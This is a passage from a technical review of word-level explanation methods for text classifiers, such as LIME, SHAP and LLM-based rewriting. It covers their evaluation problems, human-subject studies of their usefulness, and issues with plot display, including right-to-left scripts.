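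Deletion tests in other studies have related problems. *TT-XAI* (2025) compares ordinary LIME with a version that deletes only keywords and clinical terms. On 20 hospital texts, the area under the deletion curve was 0.742 for ordinary LIME and 0.668 for the restricted version. The restricted version was better at finding words whose deletion lowers the classifier's score, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on those words in intact texts. Contrast-CAT, by Han and colleagues, produces many candidate explanations, deletes each one's top words, and keeps only the candidates that cause the largest drops in score. Han and colleagues also used deletion to compare it with rival methods, so some of its advantage may come from this selection.

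Retraining is one way to avoid testing a classifier on damaged text. Pham and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words from every training and test example, trained new classifiers and measured their accuracy. Deleting a random tenth of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6 to 89.2 percent, while deleting the top-ranked tenth lowered it to 74.6 percent with leave-one-out rankings and 76.2 percent with BERT filling. The top-ranked words were clearly informative about the labels, but retraining produces a different classifier. If the original relied only on "superb", and "wonderful" usually occurs in the same reviews, the new classifier can switch to "wonderful" and keep its accuracy, so a faithful explanation would fail the test.

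A more modest check is to randomise part of the classifier and see whether the explanation's word weights change. If they stay the same, they can't be describing that classifier. Pham and colleagues randomised the final layer three times. Each time, filling in removed words with BERT still gave "hot" and "air" in "hot air balloons" weights near zero, because BERT could guess both words from the context.

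Zaman and Belinkov test explanations without deleting words. They give a multilingual classifier an English text and its translation, match up the words, and measure the correlation between the two explanations. LIME's average correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.23 for Shapley values and 0.72 for the best gradient method. LIME did poorly, but the test measures consistency, and a method that ranked words by length could do quite well without querying the classifier. Much of the gap also comes from the signs of the word scores. The best gradient method ignores them, and its correlation fell to 0.06 when Zaman and Belinkov kept them.

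High agreement between explanation methods doesn't establish that the named words are the ones the classifier used, because SHAP, LIME and single-word removal all alter the text and could share the same error. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared these three methods and two gradient methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories, measuring how many of the top 20 tokens each pair of methods shared. The methods agreed well on clearly defined categories and much less on the vague "general" category, where the classifier also made the most mistakes. Low agreement may be a useful warning that a prediction is doubtful.

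### Broken text

LIME fits its surrogate to the classifier's scores for many copies of a film review with words removed, such as "The but the superb". The classifier was probably never trained on text like this. If it behaves oddly on such fragments, the word weights describe that odd behaviour.

Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on altered texts:

| Alteration | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
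|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Replace one word using BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Delete many words, as LIME does | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

The large drops in the last row combine the effect of lost evidence with that of any odd behaviour by the classifiers, and the test can't separate the two. A copy of a positive review without "superb" may no longer be positive, and a careful human reader would also get such copies "wrong".

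The problem is clearest when the label depends on grammar. Suppose a classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and it correctly rejects "The boys was late". Most deletions produce another unacceptable sentence, such as "The was late" or "boys late", so the score hardly changes. The few acceptable copies could be very informative, but LIME fits the regression mostly to sentences with new errors.

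Broken text also makes it possible to deceive LIME. Lopardo and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the weaknesses of methods like it. Someone could hide a classifier's reliance on people's names by making it use names in normal sentences but ignore them in sentences with words removed. LIME's explanation would then be based almost entirely on cases where the classifier ignores names.

Defenders of deletion can reply that it isolates words cleanly. When LIME deletes "superb", it adds nothing to the text that could affect the score, and the row of zeros and ones records the change exactly. The results for single words support this reply. Deleting one word reduced the classifiers' accuracy only slightly, and Pham and colleagues found no evidence on four further tests that BERT filling was better than leave-one-out deletion.

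The reply is weaker for LIME because it deletes so many words at once. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's copies of the text, the explanations did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, but agreed slightly less with the words that people had marked as important (an F1 score of 0.557 instead of 0.568). F1 combines the share of words in the explanation that people had marked with the share of marked words that the explanation included.

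### Having a language model fill the gaps

Large language models can write much more natural altered copies of a text than BERT can. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate variations of the original text, where LIME only deletes words. It also returns a set of edits that would influence the classifier's decision.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that LLiMe's paraphrases change too much at once. If a paraphrase alters the vocabulary, the word order and the tone, a linear surrogate can't tell which change moved the score. Their own method keeps LIME's rows of zeros and ones and controls the rewriting more tightly:

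1. Choose which words of the text to keep and which to replace.
2. Have a language model write exactly one new text for that choice. It must keep the chosen words unchanged and fill the gaps fluently.
3. In half of the copies, tell the language model to preserve the predicted label. In the other half, tell it to push the text towards a different label, and forbid synonyms such as "poor" for "terrible".
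4. Run the classifier on the copies and fit a weighted linear surrogate. The sample weights combine the overlap in words with the similarity in meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 20 copies per text, compared with LIME's usual 5,000. All 20 came from one request, so explaining 150 texts took 150 requests and just under an hour. LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours. But 20 copies are very few for a regression. A sentence with 20 distinct words has at least as many unknown weights as copies, so the estimated weights depend partly on the regression's penalty on large weights.

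The test used BERT classifiers and 50 correctly labelled texts from each of three data sets: SST-2 (film-review sentences), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). It measured how well each method's ranking of words matched the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

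| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three data sets, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34, 87 and 135 percent. They describe this as better explanation fidelity, but the test measures agreement with words that people marked, which is plausibility and doesn't show whether the classifier used those words. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't solve this problem, because a classifier can reach the right answer using words that no person would mark, as the newsgroup classifier did.

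### Why plain LIME scored below chance

The percentages are large largely because LIME's scores are low. LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, where a method with no signal should score about 0.5, so its ranking was inversely related to the human marks. Mihaila and colleagues' explanation, that broken text provides no signal, doesn't account for this. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM's 0.598 and 0.627.

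Reversed signs could produce this pattern. By default, the lime package explains label 1, whatever label the classifier chose. If "acceptable" was label 1 for CoLA, as it usually is, LIME's weights would have measured support for "acceptable", while people marked the words that made the sentence unacceptable. With two labels, this reverses every sign. The same could have happened on HateXplain if label 1 was "normal", since the test contained no normal posts. On SST-2, half of the sentences were positive and half negative, so about half of the rankings would have been reversed. If one half scores a and the other 1 − a, the average is exactly 0.5, which is close to LIME's score of 0.510.

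This is only a conjecture, because Mihaila and colleagues don't say which label they had LIME explain or whether they ranked words by signed weight or by absolute size. Reversed signs wouldn't matter if they used absolute size. Deleting words could also have pushed the CoLA score below chance if the broken sentences looked even less acceptable, since every word would then count against the label "unacceptable".

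Mihaila and colleagues also say that they used LIME's default kernel width of 0.75, but the documentation gives 25 as the default for text and 0.75 only for tables. On the scale for text, a width of 0.75 would give a copy missing one of 20 words a sample weight of about 0.003, and copies missing more words would have almost no weight.

Pham and colleagues got a better result for LIME on similar film-review sentences. They set negative weights to zero before comparing LIME's word lists with human marks. On average, people had marked 48 percent of the words LIME selected, compared with 37 percent of all words, so LIME did only modestly better than chance.

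The comparison with the other methods is less dramatic but more informative. LIME-LLM beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.016 in ROC-AUC on SST-2. If the ROC-AUC of individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. On precision-recall AUC, which gives more weight to the top-ranked words, LIME-LLM scored 0.425 on SST-2, behind SHAP at 0.455 and Integrated Gradients at 0.483. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578, even though the classifier was the same.

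It is also unclear how independent the human marks were. Mihaila and colleagues first describe two people labelling the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but in their appendix they describe two people verifying marks proposed by a language model, an earlier version of Claude. If the marks began as Claude's suggestions, a method that has Claude write the copies could have an advantage.

### A filled gap asks a different question

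LIME-LLM compares "superb" with whatever the language model writes in its place, rather than with nothing, as deletion does. The new word may be what changes the score, as with contrastive text edits, but the reader doesn't see it because LIME-LLM reports only a weight for the original word.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for "positive" unless the text contains a negative word such as "dreadful", when it returns 0.1. It ignores "superb" completely, so LIME would give that word a weight close to zero. LIME-LLM deliberately replaces strong sentiment words when it tries to change the label. In 20 copies of a review, the results might be:

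| Copies | "Superb" kept | "Superb" replaced | Score of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to preserve the label | 7 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Told to change the label | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Copies that keep "superb" score 0.80 on average, and copies that replace it score 0.30. A surrogate that treats the copies equally and uses only this word would give "superb" a weight of +0.50. That weight comes from the negative words the language model added and where it added them. A word like "acting", replaced equally often in both groups, would get a weight of zero.

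The +0.50 correctly indicates that changing "superb" to a negative word would lower the score, which could help someone who wants to edit the review. It doesn't show that the classifier responded to "superb". The explanation would still match the words people mark well, because people and language models have similar ideas about which words express an opinion.

A planted cue would test this better than comparison with words that people marked. Suppose GPT-2 labels a review "positive" because of the actor's name, as in the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues. People asked to mark the reasons for the label would probably mark "superb" and leave out the name, so a method that correctly ranked the name first would score worse against their marks. If the language model kept the name in all 20 copies of the review, the regression couldn't estimate the name's effect.

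## What people can do with these explanations

The best-known use of word-level explanations is to catch a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier of atheist and Christian newsgroup posts relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". They trained a second version after removing many of the words that would be useless elsewhere, and tested both versions on 819 web pages about each topic.

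| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by results on the test posts would have deployed the original classifier, but on the web pages it did little better than guessing, which scores 50 percent.

### Spotting a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether non-experts could pick the classifier that would do better in the real world. They recruited crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and showed each one six posts, with six words of explanation from each classifier side by side. Two groups of 100 workers saw LIME's explanations, and two saw those of a greedy search that removes one word at a time. For each method, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts selected by a procedure called submodular pick.

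Submodular pick looks for posts whose explanations cover many important words without repeating one another. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i, the word's overall importance is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The procedure adds one post at a time, choosing the post whose explanation adds the most word importance not yet covered. Once the set includes a post with "Posting" in its explanation, that word no longer counts toward choosing another post. This greedy method always reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage.

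Workers in all four groups were good at finding the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy search, and much better with selected posts than with random ones. But all 400 workers judged the same two classifiers. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added to reading the posts.

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five new workers. A third round turned the resulting 50 classifiers into 250. The workers didn't know about the web pages, yet accuracy on those pages rose and the classifiers became more alike. Each round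 took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With selected posts, the three rounds removed about 200 words, 174 of which had each been marked by at least half of the workers.

This is good evidence that people can find gross faults, at least when the faulty words are unrelated to the subject. The workers judged words by their meaning, so they would probably have kept a misleading word that sounded religious.

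Ribeiro and colleagues found something similar with pictures. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice and there was no control group, so a second look at the pictures may explain some of the change.

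None of these experiments tested whether people can judge a single decision. A worker who sees "Posting" and "Host" in several explanations can tell that the classifier is bad without knowing whether it labelled any particular post correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues did study trust in single predictions, but with simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and a program rejected a prediction if removing those features changed the prediction of LIME's surrogate. LIME did better than the rival methods, but the program was given the exact list of untrustworthy features and made no arithmetic mistakes, advantages that a person reading a word list doesn't have.

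Choosing between classifiers is also harder when they differ only in degree. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether word attributions could pick the fairest of several detectors of toxic comments. It measured unfairness by how much a prediction changes when a comment mentions a different social group. The researchers ranked the detectors by the average weight that the explanations gave to words for such groups. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness directly on a validation set.

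Within a single detector, the attributions were good at identifying unfair predictions. The researchers took 4,000 predictions and flagged the half in which a gradient method gave the most weight to words about race. Average unfairness was 5.02 among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest. These comparisons were automatic and involved no human readers, but they suggest that a direct test is better for comparing classifiers when a developer already suspects a particular fault, while word lists are more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a reliance on the word "Posting".

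### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands why a classifier made a decision should be better at predicting its other decisions. Researchers call this simulatability and measure it in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the classifier's label for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text and the classifier's label for it, then predict its label for an edited version.

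In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of a neural network that classified film-review sentences, or of one that predicted income from a table of personal data. They predicted first without explanations and then again with them, so the change in accuracy measured the explanations' effect. In the forward tests, the explanations were for other examples, so they couldn't give the answer away. The test items included equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, so guessing the true label didn't help.

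The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error, and the students' average ratings of the text explanations on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Change, film reviews | Change, personal data | Rating, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, five words | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.86 |
| Most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.45 |
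| Edits that change the label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.85 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.47 |

On film reviews, where the students' average accuracy without explanations was 63 percent, no method clearly helped. The margins are wide because each row is based on about 200 answers per data set. LIME's true effect on text could be anywhere from a loss of nine points to a gain of eleven. Its gain on personal data is the only clear one in the table, but with ten comparisons, one such result could be luck.

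Students rated LIME's text explanations highest, although the explanations barely helped them. Across all methods, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on text was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helps them.

One test item shows why a word list can fail. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the label changed to negative. LIME listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, against an intercept of 0.91, so the list gave readers no reason to expect that changing them would matter. LIME also couldn't have measured the effect of "devoid", because it wasn't in the original. Only 7 of 13 answers were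 right after the students had seen the explanations, and no method improved on their earlier guesses.

LIME did better on "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", giving "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edited version kept the two positive words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could reasonably expect the label to stay positive. With explanations from LIME or the most similar case, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6.

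Newer studies often replace the human reader with a language model, which is cheaper. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model tried to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Explanations that named single words barely improved the predictions or made them worse, apparently because the words lacked context. Explanations that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Using a language model to rewrite the evidence as fluent prose added very little.

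That result agrees with Hase and Bansal's, but it doesn't show what people would do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the reader may predict the other model's answer without using the highlighted words if it can answer the question by itself.

### Deciding with the classifier's help

Most users want to make good decisions themselves and don't need to predict the classifier's. A useful explanation would lead them to accept the classifier's correct labels and reject its mistakes. The risk is over-reliance, where people accept wrong labels as well.

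In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring, with or without suggestions from an AI system. Some saw only the suggested label, and others also saw highlighted passages, written reasoning or both. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more mistakes than people who worked unaided. This happened in every format, including the label alone and the label with highlighting. Crowd workers followed wrong suggestions more often than tutors did, except when the explanation was written reasoning without highlighting.

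*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with written explanations of predictions from tabular data. Participants saw a prediction alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The reported statistics imply 320 participants if each worked on one data set. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but participants followed the prediction more often with a neutrally worded explanation than without one (p = 0.03). The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in reliance.

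People can also misjudge a classifier while correcting its word lists. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants reviewed the topics a system had assigned to texts. Some could also edit the list of words most relevant to each topic. Participants in every group thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. In a similar experiment with objects in photographs, participants thought a system of constant accuracy was getting worse.

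This matters for repairs like those in the newsgroup experiment, where the workers' impressions would not have been enough to show that deleting words had helped. Ribeiro and colleagues could show it because they measured accuracy on outside web pages.

### Whether contrast suits people

Contrastive explanations might do better, since philosophers and psychologists hold that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Yin and Neubig tested this with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two easily confused words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 guesses. GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability to the correct word in half of the sentences.

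| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by 1.6 points for the gradient method (13 more correct guesses out of 800) and 1.5 points for erasure (12 more). Yin and Neubig report both gains as significant, using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. The gains are still small, and if the guesses were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than either gain.

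The students mostly seem to have guessed the word that fitted the sentence. They were right about three quarters of the time when GPT-2 was right, and about half the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, contrastive explanations improved their accuracy by only four points compared with no explanation, which is little help to someone looking for errors.

The foil affected how useful students found the explanations much more than it affected their accuracy. Students rated contrastive erasure useful 65 percent of the time, against 47 percent for ordinary erasure. Unlike in Hase and Bansal's study, the ratings gave some indication of whether students were right. With contrastive erasure, students were right 71 percent of the time when they found the explanation useful and 54 percent when they didn't. This may be because they found explanations more useful on easy sentences.

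GPT-2 chooses from tens of thousands of words, so these results may not apply to a classifier with a few labels. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They had three people mark the words that explained the label in each of 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one task, the annotators marked words that explained why the person was described as, say, a nurse, and in the other, why the person was described as a nurse rather than a physician.

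People marked four words on average when asked the contrastive question, compared with eight for the ordinary question. In a surgeon's biography, the contrastive question led them to leave out "medical degree", which a physician would also have. The theory of contrastive explanation predicts this pattern. But some of the difference may come from the procedure, because the contrastive task had a selection round for annotators and partly different guidelines.

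Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical choices and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the profession, about the same as between annotators doing the same task. They conclude that people don't necessarily give contrastive explanations.

Kappa can fall well within the observed range even when the foil removes half of the explanation. For example, if a biography has 60 words, the ordinary answer marks eight of them, and the contrastive answer keeps only the four that rule out the foil, kappa is 0.63. The result does show that contrastive answers mostly reuse words from ordinary ones, but people who answer an ordinary "why" may still have a foil in mind. Someone who marks "medical degree" may be comparing the surgeon with people outside medicine.

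The annotators were also explaining labels they had been given, and nobody tested whether either kind of answer helped a reader. The annotators' choices don't show what a classifier uses. None of their explanations contained gendered words, but gendered words were among the five most important words in the models' explanations for "nurse" and "surgeon".

### When the labels are many or close

Eberle and colleagues also compared ordinary and contrastive explanations of the classifiers themselves. In sentiment classification with two labels, the two kinds of explanation selected almost the same words (kappa of 0.99), as expected, since a foil adds nothing when there are only two labels.

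With more labels, the result depended on the model. The table shows the range of rank correlations between the two kinds of explanation across three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

Naming the foil changed little for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but much more for T5, which writes the label as text instead of choosing from a short list. That fits Yin and Neubig's argument that a foil matters most when there are many candidates.

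The two kinds of explanation also differed more when the classifier was less certain. People are most likely to question those decisions, so an average over all decisions may understate the value of contrast. Eberle and colleagues caution that a dentist and a psychologist are easy to tell apart, and that results could differ with hundreds of closely related labels. Jacovi and colleagues' comparison of "paralegal" with "attorney" shows how much a close foil can reveal.

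But more labels also mean more foils. A classifier with n labels has n − 1 possible foils for each decision and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of labels. With 27 professions, there are 26 foils for each biography and 351 pairs. With 150 labels, there are 149 foils for each decision and 11,175 pairs. Nobody can read explanations for all of them, so someone has to choose which foils to use.

For *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024), Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues worked on this problem for a year with six language-processing specialists. Their program, SemLa, places all the texts on a map with similar ones close together. It also lists the pairs of labels that the classifier confuses most often, so a developer can start with those instead of checking every pair. The specialists found the program useful, but again, their opinion doesn't show that it leads to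 better decisions.

Battogtokh and colleagues also object that contrastive methods can identify the word that separates two labels without showing how it relates to either. In the Leeds biography, "surgery" had a contrastive weight of −0.10 for "dentist" rather than "surgeon". The word supported both professions, but only the separate weights, +0.05 for "dentist" and +0.15 for "surgeon", show this. Printing all three numbers would answer the objection but make the display longer.

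Shorter explanations may be the most dependable benefit of contrast. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, also found contrastive explanations significantly shorter. It cites an earlier study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding but did help them decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. So a foil may help with some tasks and not others. None of these studies measured whether a foil helps people predict or correct the decisions of a text classifier with a fixed list of labels.

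### Colour, opposing words and script

Most tools show word weights as coloured text or a bar chart, but the meaning of the colours varies. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, green marks symptoms that support the prediction and red marks evidence against it. Eberle and colleagues and Yin and Neubig use red for supporting words and blue for opposing ones. A reader who switches between these displays without checking the key will mistake supporting words for opposing ones, or the reverse.

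In a contrastive explanation, "positive" could mean support for the fact or support for the fact over the foil. Naming the labels avoids this ambiguity. For the newsgroup posts, Ribeiro and colleagues coloured words green if they pointed to Christianity and magenta if they pointed to atheism. A display for the Leeds biography could similarly use one colour for "towards dentist" and another for "towards surgeon".

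Displays should include words that count against the predicted label. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a display that hides them would highlight only "superb" and make the decision look less contested than it was. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly because it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted only the regions that supported a label, which shows what made the label seem possible but not what counted against it.

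The depth of the shading can mislead too. If a program always gives the largest weight the darkest shade, words with weights below 0.04 in the "bittersweet" review look as important as words with weights of 0.40 in another. Printing the numbers next to the words prevents this. Hase and Bansal also showed their students the intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output. From an intercept of 0.91, a careful reader could see that the five listed words explained very little. SemLa shows several measures of word importance together so that users don't rely too much on any one of them.

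People can use these explanations only if they can read the words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* shows that LIME and SHAP plots are often unreadable in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which run from right to left. The weights are correct, but Matplotlib, which draws the plots, put the letters in the wrong order and broke the connections between them. The usual workaround reshapes and reverses the text before plotting. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, changed how the library handles text, which made the workaround harmful.

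The researchers drew 200 words per language, read them back with text-recognition software and calculated the character error rate. This is the number of character changes needed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length, so lower is better.

| Language | 3.10.8, default | 3.10.8, workaround | 3.11.0, default | 3.11.0, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
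| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version already reverses the text, so the workaround reverses it again. Code that drew readable Arabic labels before the update now draws unreadable ones, without any error message. Urdu failed in the old version even with the workaround, because the Urdu font lacks the special characters the workaround inserts. The remaining error rate of 0.344 for Urdu mostly reflects the limits of the recognition software.

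The researchers' package, SHAP-RTL, draws correct labels under both versions. But it inserts the labels as pictures, so screen readers can't read them, and the bars still run from left to right. Machine recognition shows only that the letters are legible. The researchers say a study with native speakers is still needed to find out whether people understand the corrected plots better.
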